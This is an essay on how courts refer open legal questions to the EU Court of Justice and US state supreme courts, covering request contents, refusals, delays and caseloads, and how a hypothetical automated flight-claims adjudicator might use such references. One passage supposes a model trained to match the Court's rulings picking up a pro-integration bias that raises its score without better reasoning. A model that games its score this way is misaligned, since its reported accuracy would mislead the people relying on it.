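A court that refers an open legal question is writing for judges who have never seen the case file. If it words the question badly, the answering court may solve a different problem or send the question back unanswered.

### What goes into a request

Article 94 of the Court of Justice's Rules of Procedure lists what a European request must contain besides the questions. According to training material by Duesterhaus (2025), the referring court must summarise the dispute and the facts it has found, or at least the facts on which it bases its questions. It must also give the applicable national law, with any relevant case law, and explain why it is unsure about the EU provisions and how they relate to the national ones. If any of this is missing, the Court may reject the request as inadmissible.

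The Court's Recommendations to national courts, last updated in October 2024, suggest that about ten pages are often enough for a request. Brevity helps the translators because, as Klages (2025) notes, all procedural documents must exist in French, the Court's working language, as well as in the language of the case. According to a second set of notes by Duesterhaus (2025), a judge must also date and sign the request and should remove the parties' names before sending it, because later anonymisation works less well.

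*Vade mecum* (Szpunar, 2025) offers a model request with blanks for the court, the parties and the dispute. Szpunar is the Court's First Advocate General, so a referring judge can take the model seriously. Software could fill it in too, but a completed form, like machine-written reasons, would be weak evidence of the thought behind it.

The question can be short. In *Sturgeon*, the case that extended compensation from cancelled flights to long delays, a family flying home from Toronto reached Frankfurt about 25 hours late. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked, in substance, whether a flight is cancelled only if the airline abandons its original plan for it, however long the delay. If not, the court asked when a delay becomes a cancellation, and whether that depends on the delay's length.

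An American certification order has fewer compulsory parts. Under the uniform act of 1995, the referring court states the question, the facts behind the dispute and the lawyers' names, and acknowledges that the answering court may reformulate the question. If the parties can't agree on the facts, the referring court must determine them. In *Stanford v. Brandon Nursing and Rehab. Ctr., L.L.C* (2025), a nursing home resident had flicked a lighter near his oxygen machine and was badly burned. The Fifth Circuit asked Mississippi's Supreme Court for an answer to avoid misreading a Mississippi statute.

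In *Badillo v. American Brands* (2001), a federal court asked Nevada's Supreme Court whether the state recognises a legal claim for medical monitoring (check-ups for people exposed to something harmful who are not yet ill). It also asked what a claimant would have to prove. *Avoiding Rejection*, Breland's study of refused certifications, reports that the Nevada judges answered the first question by saying that no such claim exists, though a court might order monitoring as a remedy for some other wrong. They declined to answer the second because the proof would depend on which wrong the claimants alleged, and the parties hadn't said.

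### Reformulation

The Court of Justice often rewrites a question so that the answer will be useful. In *Sturgeon* it combined the German questions with Austrian ones, and read them as also asking whether passengers on delayed flights could have the same compensation as passengers on cancelled flights. It then ruled that a delayed flight is not cancelled, however long the delay, if the airline still operates it as originally planned. That answer to the question as the German court had worded it went against the family, who could claim compensation only because the Court also answered the question it had added.

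If an automated adjudicator had put its claims on hold pending the German question, and then looked in the judgment only for the answer to that question, it would have refused them all. A referring system therefore needs to record why it asked a question as well as what it asked. Somebody then has to compare the question the Court answered with the problem in the held claims.

State courts can also reformulate questions, although the drafters of the uniform act wanted to discourage large changes, which could lead a court to give advice on a dispute that nobody has. Sometimes a state court finds that the question rests on a mistake. A federal court asked Ohio's Supreme Court about the time limit and the available defences for a claim of negligent misidentification. In *Foley v. University of Dayton* (2016), the Ohio judges declined to answer the three questions, but they gave the federal court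 the information it needed by replying that no such claim exists in Ohio.

Software could easily make the same mistake. A system that has grouped 2,000 claims under "strikes" might ask how much warning of a strike an airline must have had, when the real issue is whether that kind of strike can excuse the airline at all. The system can avoid this by asking the broader question first and making the narrower one depend on the answer, as the German judges did.

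### Questions the Court of Justice will not answer

The Court of Justice must answer any admissible question. It presumes that a national court's question is relevant and refuses only when it is clear that the question has no connection with the dispute, that the problem is hypothetical, or that the request lacks the facts and law the Court needs. Before refusing, it can ask the referring court for clarification. If it has already settled the point, it may reply with a short order instead of a full judgment.

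In *Foglia v Novello* (1980), an Italian wine merchant and his customer disputed who should bear a French tax on a delivery to France. They agreed that the tax was unlawful, and seemed to have arranged their lawsuit so that an Italian court would get the Court of Justice to condemn it. The Court refused to rule because the dispute was artificial. In *Telemarsicabruzzo* (1993), the dispute was real, but the Italian judge had said so little about the facts and the national law on television frequencies that the Court could not give a useful answer.

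Under *Foglia*, the Court does not give advice in advance, so the system would have to wait for a real claim that depends on the point in doubt. This rules out one of the more attractive uses of software. A model could list every doubtful point in a new regulation on the day it takes effect, and answers before any passenger had a claim would prevent a great deal of trouble.

It would also have to keep the lead claim in dispute. An airline that expects to lose could pay that passenger, leaving no dispute to refer. Paying €250 would cost the airline far less than losing a ruling on 2,000 claims. Referring several claims against different airlines would make it harder to avoid a ruling this way.

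### When state courts decline

American state courts may refuse to answer a certified question. The uniform act provides that a state's highest court "may answer", and Breland found no state that requires its court to explain a refusal. Some states expressly excuse their courts from doing so.

State courts accept most certified questions. In the Federal Judicial Center's study of certifications from 2010 to 2018, they accepted 87 percent of the questions from the Third Circuit (the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and its neighbours), 80 percent from the Ninth, and 60 percent from the Sixth (which covers Tennessee and three other states). They refused 10, 10 and 30 percent respectively, and the federal records don't show what happened to the rest. The Sixth Circuit sent fewer questions, so a few refusals could change its percentages substantially.

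Breland studied the three state courts that had refused most often since 2000. Her figures cover January 2000 to June 2023 and include partial refusals, except in the last row.

| | Ohio | Nevada | Alabama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the court disposed of | 84 | 77 | 79 |
| Refused in full or in part | 38% | 38% | 35% |
| Refused, from federal appeals courts | 25% | 11% | 43% |
| Refused, from federal trial courts | 40% | 49% | 33% |
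| Full refusals that the court explained | 15% | 100% | 26% |

She chose these courts because they refuse often, so their rates are a poor guide to the other states. Nevada's rate also makes its court look less helpful than it was. Eleven of its 29 refusals involved two batches of questions from federal courts that raised essentially the same issues it was about to decide in another case. It decided that case, then declined the duplicates and pointed the federal courts to its ruling. Without those eleven, Nevada's refusal rate falls to 27 percent. A referring system with thousands of similar claims could also send many duplicates, so it should check the answering court's pending cases before referring a question.

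In Ohio and Nevada, trial courts were less likely than appeals courts to get an answer, probably in part because they tend to ask earlier, before anyone has established the facts. In 2014 Nevada's Supreme Court declined to answer a question in a case involving two insurers because the trial judge had made no findings on facts they disputed, and it invited the judge to try again later. In *Mack v. Williams* (2022), prison officials had strip-searched a woman who came to visit an inmate. The court answered some of the federal court's questions but not the one about due process, because the federal court's order did not explain which liberty she was relying on or what was wrong with the procedure.

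A court may also refuse a question because it was poorly argued. Alabama's court refused one about a title insurance policy because the parties' briefs had not discussed how to interpret the policy. Other questions went unanswered because they turned out to concern federal law, on which a state court has no authority. Alabama's judges have been more lenient about missing facts. They admitted in 2003 that they answer federal courts out of courtesy in circumstances where they would refuse their own trial judges. A machine probably could not expect the same courtesy.

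Breland would require state courts to decide by a deadline whether to accept a question and to give brief reasons if they refuse. She would also let them send back an order with too little detail, giving the federal court perhaps fourteen days to fix it. Software would be good at making such fixes on time. In one Nevada case, the state court allowed sixty days for clarification and dropped the question when nobody replied.

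### *Lindenberg*

Tamarin Lindenberg won a jury verdict against Jackson National Life Insurance for refusing in bad faith to pay out on a life insurance policy. The verdict included $3 million in punitive damages. A Tennessee statute limits punitive damages to the greater of $500,000 or twice the compensatory damages, which came to $700,000 in her case. She argued that the limit violated the state's constitution.

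No Tennessee court had settled the point, so the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee certified two questions about it to the Tennessee Supreme Court. The Tennessee Supreme Court held them for seven months and declined them in June 2016, suggesting that the federal appeals court could ask again. The district court then had to decide the point itself, and on 28 September 2016 it reduced the award to the statutory limit.

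The Sixth Circuit did not ask again, and in December 2018 it ruled two to one. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, Judge Clay wrote for himself and Judge Stranch that the cap violates the Tennessee constitution's right to a jury trial. Judge Larsen would have certified the question, and she also disagreed with the majority's answer.

Jackson National asked the full Sixth Circuit to rehear *Lindenberg v. Jackson National Life Insurance Company*, with support from business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce. Too few judges voted for a rehearing, and the judges published their disagreement in March 2019. Clay defended the panel and objected that some colleagues wanted to impose "rigid, mechanical" rules. Breland interprets Clay's opinion to mean that Tennessee's earlier refusal had discouraged the panel from trying again.

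Judge Bush dissented. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Lindenberg v. Jackson National Life Insurance Company* (2019), which reprints his opinion, explains that the panel had decided two unsettled points of Tennessee law. It had struck down the cap and held that state common law allows punitive damages against an insurer in a case like this. Judge Nalbandian, joined by Thapar, Bush and Larsen, went further and encouraged later courts to certify the issue to Tennessee instead of applying the panel's decision, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Lindenberg v. Jackson National Life Insurance*.

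In 2020 the Tennessee Supreme Court upheld a separate cap on damages for pain and suffering. It said the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Lindenberg* was not binding and its reasoning was unpersuasive, but it still did not rule on the cap on punitive damages. When Breland wrote in 2024, state courts had to apply the punitive cap and federal courts in Tennessee could not, so two people with identical verdicts could receive very different sums.

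Clay's reluctance is understandable after a seven-month wait that produced no answer. But the Tennessee judges had said that the appeals court could ask again, and their 2020 ruling answered certified questions from a federal trial court, so a second request might well have worked. They also deserve much of the blame, since they could have settled the matter in 2016. An automated adjudicator whose question was refused in this way would still be holding the claims, with no more information than before it asked.

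### Referring courts that propose an answer

A referring court can propose an answer to its own question. The Court of Justice invites national courts to do so briefly in its Recommendations, and under the rules for its urgent procedure, they should do so wherever possible.

For *National Courts Proposing Answers to the Questions Referred for Preliminary Ruling*, Petrić (2024) read all 720 requests that reached the Court between July 2018 and the start of 2020. In 263 of them (36.5 percent), the referring court gave some indication of its view. He then took the 99 requests that gave a clear proposal and full arguments for it. These contained 132 questions, and the Court gave the proposed answer to 72 and a different one to 60.

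Courts of last instance gave the same answer as the Court of Justice about as often as lower courts did (54 and 55 percent). Agreement was more common when the national court's reasoning overlapped more with the Court's. The answers agreed on all 22 questions where the reasoning was similar or very close, on 18 of the 19 where it overlapped by about half, and on only 32 of the 91 where it had little or nothing in common.

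This may be because good arguments persuade the Court, but Petrić claims only a correlation. The two courts could also have found the same arguments because the question was relatively easy, or the Court could have borrowed the national judges' reasons after reaching its own view. Petrić also found that the Court more often agreed with proposals that favoured European integration. A model trained to match the Court's rulings might learn the same preference, which would raise its score even if its legal reasoning did not improve.

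Judges who refer a question without proposing an answer have told researchers that they worry about looking biased, lack the time, or fear embarrassment if the Court disagrees. A machine could also look biased, at least to a passenger who reads that it has already decided against her. The other two reasons don't apply to a machine, so it would probably propose an answer every time unless its designers stopped it.

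Nobody seems to have tested whether a machine's proposal would sway the Court. The 60 disagreements suggest that its judges do not simply adopt what a national court proposes. They might treat software differently if it had a good record of forecasting their decisions. If they followed the forecast for that reason, they would be indirectly following their own past rulings rather than judging the question afresh.

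The operator could instead seal the machine's answer and publish it after the ruling. The answer could not then influence the judges, and the public would learn how often the machine's answers match the court's. The request would set out each serious reading with the best arguments for it. This would keep most of what is useful in a proposed answer, because a court can use an argument without knowing which side the writer prefers.

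### What a machine's request would need

The invented flight-claims system would take much of its factual statement from flight records, including the schedule, the arrival time and the airline's messages. Both sides should be able to read and correct the statement before it goes to the court. If they still disagree, somebody has to make a finding of fact. If the dispute is left open, the court may reply as Nevada's did to the insurers.

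The lead claim's facts also have to suit the other held claims. Suppose the lead claim concerns a strike that the airline knew about a week ahead, but in half of the 2,000 held claims it had only a few hours' warning. An answer about a week's warning might not help with those. The system can't add a second question about short notice, because that question would be hypothetical in the lead claim. It would need to refer a second claim in which the notice was short. Software should be better than a busy judge at sorting thousands of claims by the facts that might matter and picking one from each group.

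The legal part of the request should quote the provision, describe each reading of it and cite the judgments on both sides. A lawyer has to open all of these judgments, because language models sometimes invent them. The request should also state how many claims depend on the answer. Article 94 doesn't require this figure, but it would show the Court what is at stake in a dispute over €250.

### Who would argue the case

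Member states and the European Commission may submit arguments to the Court of Justice in any reference, and Petrić notes that the Commission's lawyers regularly do. The Court also has its own research service and can put questions to the parties. A passenger who can appear without a lawyer before the referring court can generally do so in Luxembourg too. Even if she writes nothing, the judges might still hear her side, provided the Commission or a government agrees with her.

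A state supreme court has no equivalent of the Commission. Outsiders can file briefs, but those with the most money at stake are the most likely to. In *Lindenberg*, Tennessee's attorney general appeared to defend the statute, and the business groups supported the insurer. Lindenberg had her own lawyers, with $3 million at stake. In a dispute over a small sum, the state judges might hear only from the company, or decline to answer the question for lack of argument.

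Software could draft the passengers' brief, but if the same system also wrote the request, it would probably overlook the same arguments in both. A human lawyer for the passengers would be safer. Suppose, for illustration, that one costs €20,000 per question. The largest open question in the invented system affects 2,000 claims, so the lawyer would cost €10 a claim. One of the smaller questions affects about 83, so the lawyer would cost €241 a claim, nearly the whole of a €250 payment. But a charge of €2.50 on each of the 200,000 claims in the system would pay for a lawyer on all 25 questions. Airlines would object to funding arguments against themselves, though passengers already help to pay the airlines' lawyers through their fares.

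## How long an answer takes and what happens to waiting cases

A passenger who gives the invented flight-claims system everything it needs on the day she files may still wait well over a year for her €250 if her claim raises an open question. According to Gaudissart, the references that the Court of Justice closed in 2025 had taken 16.9 months on average, down from 17.2 months in 2024. The *Final report* of ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, gives a longer average of 19.3 months for 2007. EIPA, the European Institute of Public Administration, points out in its training material that no rule sets a deadline for the ruling.

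The average covers only the time in Luxembourg, not the months a national court spends before it refers a question or the months it needs afterwards to decide the case. It includes the 12 percent of references that the Court closed with a short reasoned order, so a question that needs a full judgment probably takes longer than the average.

The General Court, which would normally answer the flight-claims system's questions, took an average of 16 months per case in 2025, according to the CJEU's press release *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). That figure counts a batch of 404 nearly identical cases as one. It also mostly covers other kinds of lawsuit, so nobody can yet say how quickly the General Court will usually answer references.

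### Urgent and expedited references

Article 267 requires the Court to act "with the minimum of delay" when a case concerns a person in custody, as Klages notes. Since 2008 the Court has had an urgent procedure for such cases. It covers only the area of freedom, security and justice, which includes asylum, border control and cooperation between criminal courts. The dispute must also be urgent, which it usually is if the answer could lead to a detainee's release.

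To save time, the Court accepts written arguments only from the parties, the referring court's country and the EU institutions. Other governments have to wait for the hearing. In extreme urgency, the judges can skip the written stage.

The expedited procedure has existed since 2000. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, it is available for any type of case that by its nature requires a quick decision. The Court puts such a case ahead of others and shortens the time for written arguments.

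The Court rarely uses either procedure. In 2025, one of them was requested or proposed in 88 cases, about a tenth of all cases brought before the Court. Gaudissart counts four cases in which the Court used the urgent procedure and three in which it used the expedited one. The Court's president started the expedited procedure himself in one of those three cases, which concerned people fleeing to the EU in large numbers.

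CJEU's *Case C-313/25 PPU [Adrar]* (2025) was one of the four urgent cases. The Dutch authorities detained an Algerian man on 10 April 2025 to deport him. He said that he feared inhuman treatment in Algeria and that his baby was in France. Nobody had examined whether these facts ruled out his deportation, and Dutch law did not let the judge reviewing his detention do so. On 6 May the judge asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required that examination. The Court agreed on 21 May to treat the case as urgent, and on 4 September it ruled that the judge must check whether the man would face inhuman treatment, even if he had not raised the point.

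The ruling took 121 days. The reference in *Remling*, the Dutch case about unexplained refusals to refer, took 27 months under the ordinary procedure, according to the dates in CJEU's *Case C-767/23 [Remling]* (2026).

| | *Adrar* (urgent) | *Remling* (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|
| From the request to the hearing | 56 days | 447 days |
| From the hearing to the Advocate General's opinion | 31 days | 114 days |
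| From the opinion to the judgment | 34 days | 271 days |
| Total | 121 days | 832 days |

The procedure explains only part of the difference. Thirteen judges decided *Remling* and five decided *Adrar*, and *Remling* was slow even for an ordinary reference. EU law normally limits detention before deportation to six months, with up to twelve more in some circumstances, so even with an average wait, the Algerian man could have reached the six-month limit long before an answer arrived.

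An automated adjudicator for flight claims could not use the urgent procedure, because passenger compensation falls under transport law. It would also be unlikely to get the expedited procedure, because the Court has repeatedly held that a case does not deserve priority just because it affects many people or a lot of money. Software could write its request within a day of finding the question, but the Court would take just as long to answer.

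### Waiting times in the United States

An American referring court first waits to learn whether the state court will answer. The Federal Judicial Center's study of certifications from 2010 to 2018 found that state courts took a median of about two months to accept questions from the Third and Ninth Circuits. That fits the practice in California, where many of the Ninth Circuit's questions go. *Keeping the Ninth Circuit waiting a bit* (2013), a post on the law firm blog At The Lectern, explains that the state's rules set no deadline for deciding whether to accept a question. The California Supreme Court seemed to apply the same 60-day limit it has for deciding whether to hear an appeal, with a possible 30-day extension.

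The opinion then takes more time, which varies by case. Delaware's judges answered the SEC in 20 days, while Louisiana's took about nine months in *Mckesson*.

The median appeal took 36.5 months in one of the study's three appeals courts, 27 in another and 25.5 in the third. The researchers warn that their Ninth Circuit dates should be treated with caution, so small differences between the courts should be given little weight. These totals include the time before certification and after the answer, so they aren't directly comparable with the European figure of 16.9 months, but they are closer to what a litigant experiences.

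In *Perry v. Brown*, same-sex couples outside the lawsuit had to wait too. A federal judge had struck down California's ban on same-sex marriage in 2010, and the Ninth Circuit had suspended his ruling during the appeal. State officials would not defend the ban, so on 4 January 2011 the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court whether the campaigners who had sponsored it could. The state court accepted the question in February and said yes on 17 November. While it waited for the answer, the Ninth Circuit refused to let the marriages go ahead.

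### What the referring court can do while it waits

A European court that refers a question normally stays its case. Under the Court's Recommendations, which EIPA quotes, it should do so but may still order protective measures.

The stay need not stop all work on the case. In *BK and ZhP* (2023), the Court of Justice allowed a Bulgarian criminal court to continue with the parts of a trial that the answer could not affect. An automated adjudicator could likewise establish the facts of every held claim while it waits. It should also collect facts that would matter only under some possible answers, since a crew roster or weather report may be hard to find two years later. Each claim would then be ready to decide when the ruling arrives.

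Protective measures matter most when a party would suffer serious harm before the ruling. In 1988 the British Parliament effectively barred many Spanish-controlled fishing boats from the British register. Their owners said this broke European law, and an English court referred the question in March 1989. The boats lay idle in the meantime. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, thought English law did not let it suspend an Act of Parliament while the case was pending, so it made a separate reference to ask whether European law did. In *Factortame* (1990) the Court of Justice ruled that a national court must set aside a rule of national law if that rule is the only thing preventing it from granting interim relief. The owners obtained interim relief that year, and the Court answered the main question in 1991.

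A court would rarely grant interim relief to a passenger waiting for €250, because she can usually be paid later with interest. If a legislature wanted the system to order early payments, it would have to write that power into the statute.

### Other cases that raise the same question

A reference formally pauses only the case in which a court made it. Hundreds of other judges may face the same point, and each has to decide whether to wait. EU law does not generally require them to wait, and under *X and van Dijk* even a supreme court can be free to decide without waiting.

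Countries differ on when a judge can stay a case to wait for a ruling. EIPA's material describes a Spanish rule that lets a judge do so when another court's reference on the same question is already pending. German criminal judges have less freedom to do this. When a Berlin trial court stayed a prosecution, prosecutors objected that waiting for the CJEU would breach the duty to proceed quickly. According to the CJEU, Berlin's higher regional court overturned the stay in September 2023. The Berlin court said that judges generally cannot stay a case to clear up a legal question, but that waiting for a test case that has led to a reference may be justified as an exception.

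Airlines have asked English courts for such stays. In February 2015 a judge in Liverpool refused to put claims against Jet2 and other airlines on hold until the Court of Justice answered a question from a Dutch court about technical faults. The English Court of Appeal had already decided the point in passengers' favour. The Court of Justice did the same that September in *van der Lans*, so a stay would only have delayed the passengers' compensation by seven months.

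The judge in the Liverpool claims had a binding judgment to follow, which an automated adjudicator with an open question does not have. Even so, he was arguably lucky. If the court in Luxembourg had ruled for the airlines, they would have paid compensation they did not owe and would have had trouble getting it back. The Liverpool claims still show why the system should not hold claims whenever a related question has been referred, because an airline that wants to delay payment can nearly always find one.

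A machine would at least treat all the claims it handles alike. When human judges decide separately whether to wait for the answer to a referred question, one passenger can be paid while another from the same flight has her case stayed.

### Reopening decisions that were final

In a ruling, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg normally explains what the law has meant since it came into force, so the ruling also applies to earlier events. In *Nelson*, airlines asked the Court to apply its interpretation of the flight regulation only to the future, and the Court refused. But a claimant whose case has already ended may be unable to benefit from a ruling, because legal systems also protect final decisions.

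*Kühne & Heitz* (2004) is the main exception. A Dutch company exported chicken pieces, declared them as legs and received export subsidies. The Dutch authorities reclassified the pieces and demanded money back. In 1991 the company lost in a court of last instance, which did not refer the question to the Court of Justice. Three years later, in another exporter's case, the Court of Justice interpreted "legs" in a way that suggested the company had been right, and the company asked for its money.

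The Court of Justice held that the authority had to reconsider its decision because of four circumstances. Dutch law allowed the authority to reopen final decisions, a court of last instance had upheld this one, that court had misread European law without making a reference, and the company had complained as soon as it learned of the later ruling. The authority still had to protect the interests of third parties.

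Few people with small claims would meet these conditions, since hardly any of them take a refusal to a court of last instance. In *Kempter* (2008) the Court relaxed the test a little by holding that the claimant need not have raised the point of EU law in the earlier case. It also held that EU law sets no fixed deadline for the request, though national law may set a reasonable one.

*Kühne & Heitz* also concerns decisions by public authorities. In *Kapferer* (2006), a consumer's dispute with a mail-order company, the Court held that EU law does not require a national court to set aside its finality rules to correct a judgment that breaches EU law. So if an automated adjudicator counted as a court, as it would have to to refer questions itself, its wrong decisions would be harder to reopen than an agency's. Finality was also an obstacle for Gerda DeWeerth when she tried to recover her Monet.

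### Three policies for claims that turn on a referred question

An automated adjudicator that has referred a question could hold the other claims that depend on the answer, decide them provisionally and correct them later, or decide them finally. The table shows who would lose what under each policy in a dispute between passengers and an airline.

| Policy | If the answer favours passengers | If the answer favours the airline |
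|---|---|---|
| Hold | Passengers get their money late | Passengers have waited for a refusal |
| Pay provisionally | Nobody loses | The airline has to recover the payments |
| Refuse provisionally | Passengers get their money late | Nobody loses |
| Pay finally | Nobody loses | The airline loses the money for good |
| Refuse finally | Passengers lose the money for good | Nobody loses |

#### Holding the claims

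Holding cases avoids wrong decisions, but passengers bear the burden of the wait, while the airline keeps the money and has no reason to want a quick answer. Interest can make up for the delay itself, but it does not help a passenger whose airline goes bankrupt in the meantime, or one who accepts €100 now because she cannot face another year of waiting.

The system could remove most of these problems by making the airline pay each disputed sum into a separate account. The money would then go, with interest, to whoever turned out to be right. Airlines would object, fairly, to tying up cash they may not owe, but a solvent company would lose only the use of the money for a year or two.

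Held claims also pile up, because new ones arrive while the first wait. In the invented system, the largest open question affects 2,000 claims a year, so after 16.9 months about 2,800 would be on hold. Passengers who have not yet claimed need protection too, because national time limits for flight claims differ and a passenger who waits for the ruling before filing may miss her deadline.

#### Deciding provisionally

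Human courts rarely decide thousands of cases provisionally, because someone would have to reopen every file to redo them. Software makes this much easier. If the system has marked each claim that depended on the referred question and stored the facts, it can apply the answer to all of them in an afternoon. Nobody would need to apply for a review, as the company in *Kühne & Heitz* had to.

The rerun takes little work only if the system recorded the right facts. If the court's answer depends on a fact the system didn't collect, somebody has to investigate each claim again. If the system uses a trained model, retraining it on the new ruling could also change its decisions on unrelated points. The operator should compare the results before and after retraining, and have a lawyer review any unmarked claim whose result changed. The operator should also keep provisional decisions out of the training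 data.

Wrong payments are much harder to correct than wrong refusals. If an airline has wrongly refused 2,000 claims, the claimants have a single debtor who is easy to find, and it can pay them all at once. If it has wrongly paid the claims, it must ask 2,000 people to return €250 each. Some will have moved or closed their bank accounts, and others will have spent the money in good faith, which is a defence in some legal systems. Recovering the money could easily cost more than it is worth, so in practice the airline would bear the loss.

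This suggests refusing provisionally, which leaves the money with the party who can most easily be made to pay. But the passenger would still be waiting, as with a held claim, and would have a more discouraging letter. Many people would read "refused" and give up, or throw away their documents. Holding the claim openly is better unless the correction and the payment are both automatic.

The balance changes when the claimant needs the money before the court answers. Someone claiming a disability benefit may need it for rent, and a state can bear a few wrong payments more easily than she can go 17 months without income. In such cases the system should pay provisionally, and the law should provide in advance that the state will not reclaim the money unless she misled it.

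Some decisions cannot be corrected. If the Dutch authorities had deported the Algerian man in *Adrar* and he had been tortured, rerunning his case would not have helped him. A system that handled such cases would have to suspend the deportation until the answer came. It would also need a human judge to decide whether he should stay in detention, because otherwise he would be detained for as long as his claim was on hold.

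#### Deciding finally

Making a final decision without waiting for the court's answer spares everyone the delay, but the loser bears the consequences of any mistake. Federal judges decide cases this way whenever they make an Erie guess. This approach can be reasonable if the guess is very likely to be right and the sum in dispute is small, since many passengers might prefer a quick answer to a perfect one.

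But the system would make the same guess in every claim. Suppose it had an 80 percent chance of being right. Human judges guessing separately with the same odds would wrongly refuse roughly one good claim in five, while the system would have a one-in-five chance of wrongly refusing all of them. The expected loss is the same, but one side would bear all of it, and the airline could plan around a wrong rule for as long as it lasted.

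The policy would also be hard to defend in Europe. Where small claims cannot be appealed, the adjudicator would be a court of last instance, if it counted as a court. It could not refer a question because it doubted the answer and then treat the same answer as beyond reasonable doubt in 2,000 other claims.

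## How many questions the higher courts can answer

Software could send the higher courts far more questions than human judges do, because judges write them one at a time. If the invented flight-claims system sent a separate request for each of the 4,000 claims that depend on an open question, it would send about six times as many in a year as all the EU's national courts together.

### The queue in Luxembourg

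National courts sent 645 requests for preliminary rulings in 2025. According to Gaudissart, the Court of Justice kept 580 of them and passed 65 to the General Court. The Court of Justice closed 561 references that year and had 772 pending at year's end.

Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, connects these figures with the time an answer takes. It holds for any queue in which arrivals and departures roughly balance, whether at a supermarket checkout or in a hospital ward. For a court it takes this form:

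pending cases = cases closed per year × average wait in years

Dividing 772 by 561 gives 1.38 years, or about 16.5 months, close to the 16.9 months the Court reports. The figures needn't match exactly, because the Court's average covers cases that finished in 2025, while the 772 cases are still pending.

Suppose the Court received and closed 561 cases a year, and national courts then began sending 100 more requests a year while the Court still closed 561. After one year the queue would be 100 cases longer, which would take the Court about two months (100/561 of a year) to work through. A new request would therefore wait about two months longer after one year, four months longer after two, and almost eleven months longer after five. The wait would keep growing as long as the Court received more cases than it closed.

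An increase of that size has already happened, since the Court received 518 requests in 2023, according to Mondaq's *Partial transfer of preliminary reference procedures to the General Court*, and 127 more than that in 2025. Ovádek's online tracker, *Judicial Proceedings in the European Union* (2026), gives two simple forecasts for cases of all kinds at the Court of Justice in 2026, 1,028 and 1,147, compared with 889 in 2025. Both may well be too high, because the model uses past totals and doesn't adjust for the cases that now go to the General Court.

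The Court cannot easily speed up to match. The member states' governments appoint its judges by common accord, and Gaudissart notes that when he was writing, a judge who had left in February 2024 still had no successor. Translation is another limit. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Annual Report 2025* counts 600 lawyer-linguists, who received 1,405,000 pages that year and translated 1,386,000. The Court saves some effort by deciding more cases without an Advocate General's opinion. Opinions preceded 31 percent of the decisions that closed cases in 2025, down from 39 percent in 2024.

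### Texas

A state supreme court handles far fewer cases. *A Question on Certified Questions* (Casady, 2023) reports that the Texas Supreme Court disposed of an average of 68.2 cases a term over five years. The Fifth Circuit sent it five certified questions in 2021 and six in 2022, after averaging 1.8 a year over the previous 24 years. The six questions in 2022 equal about 9 percent of the number of cases the court disposed of in an average term.

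Nathan Hecht, then the chief justice, told Casady that the extra questions had not displaced any cases from the state's own courts. His court had last refused a question from the Fifth Circuit in 1991. Considering how many would be too many, he said "maybe if they certified 30 questions". The invented system's 25 questions would bring Texas close to that number even before counting the Fifth Circuit's own.

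Hecht was unconcerned partly because the Fifth Circuit writes an opinion explaining why each question qualifies. Writing one takes a judge days, which helps to limit the number of questions, but software could write 25 in a morning. One Texas lawyer also credited the goodwill between the two courts, and pointed out that Hecht was married to the Fifth Circuit's chief judge, but few software suppliers will have such close ties to a court.

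### The transfer to the General Court

The EU legislature responded to the growing queue by transferring some questions to the General Court. Since October 2024 that court has answered questions in six areas: value added tax, excise duties, the Customs Code, the classification of goods for tariffs, compensation for passengers, and trading in greenhouse gas allowances. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Jurisdiction to hear and determine questions referred for a preliminary ruling* (2024) explains that these areas were chosen because they are easy to separate from the rest of EU law, already have a large body of case law, and rarely raise questions of principle.

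According to the same press release, the six areas accounted for about 20 percent of all references. In 2025 the 65 transferred requests made up only 10 percent. That year's wave of Italian asylum references explains a little of the shortfall, but even without any Italian requests the share would have been about 12 percent. The transfer still helped, because if the Court of Justice had kept those 65 requests and closed no more cases than it did, its queue would have grown by another 1.4 months.

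National courts still send every request to the Court of Justice, which decides which court will hear it. The Court of Justice keeps a request that also concerns another area of law, or that raises an independent question about the treaties, fundamental rights, general principles or international law. The General Court can send a case back to the Court of Justice if it needs a decision of principle. After the General Court rules, the First Advocate General has a month to propose a review if the ruling seriously threatens the consistency of EU law. An automated adjudicator should therefore wait for that month to pass before it applies the answer to the claims it has put on hold.

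The General Court has room for more work. It has 54 judges, and *CJEU* (Riehle, 2026) reports that its backlog of 1,167 cases at the end of 2025 was the lowest in 18 years. But its queue of references has only begun to form. It received 65 in 2025 and closed 16. Those 16 took an average of 6.2 months, but that average understates how long references take, because slower cases had not had time to finish. For example, a Düsseldorf court that asked about a delayed flight in December 2024 got its answer in March 2026.

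### Short orders and joined cases

The Court of Justice closed about 67 of its 561 references in 2025 by order, either because the point was settled or obvious or because the request was defective. An order spares the judges a hearing and a full judgment, but someone must still register, translate and read the request. An adjudicator that searched the case law properly would rarely send a request that ended in such an order.

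Courts save far more work when they join similar cases. In 2025, the General Court closed 404 nearly identical cases that former members of the European Parliament had brought over their supplementary pensions. It closed 1,527 cases in total that year, or 1,124 if those 404 are counted as one.

### Fifty Italian references on one point

Italy uses a faster procedure for asylum seekers from countries on its list of "safe countries of origin", and in October 2024 it began detaining some of them in Albania. According to the Asylum Information Database's *Safe country of origin* (2026), a Rome court refused to approve the first detentions. The court relied on a Court of Justice ruling from two weeks earlier that a country cannot be on such a list if part of its territory is excluded. The Italian government then wrote a revised list into legislation but still allowed exceptions for certain categories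 of people. Italian judges doubted that EU law permitted those exceptions either.

Courts in Bologna, Palermo and Rome referred the issue within weeks. The Court of Justice had 12 Italian references on safe countries by 3 December, according to ANSA's *ECJ says hearing on countries of safe origin in February* (2024). EuMigrLab's *Safe Countries of Origin* later put the number at about fifty.

The Court's president joined two references from Rome, known as *Alace* and *Canpelli*, and put them on the expedited track, while the others waited. Giustizia Insieme's *La Corte di giustizia sulla nozione di “paese sicuro”* (2025) attributes the priority to the importance of the issues and the risk of conflicting decisions. The Court gave judgment on 1 August 2025, about nine months after the Rome judges referred their questions. It held that a member state may not designate a country as safe, even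 by statute, if the country fails the conditions for some categories of people.

Here one judgment settled the main issue for all fifty references. If each had needed a separate answer, they would have added about a month to everybody's wait. The estimate of two extra months for every 100 requests therefore assumes that each request raises a different question, and it greatly overstates the delay when all 100 raise the same one.

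### National procedures for repeated questions

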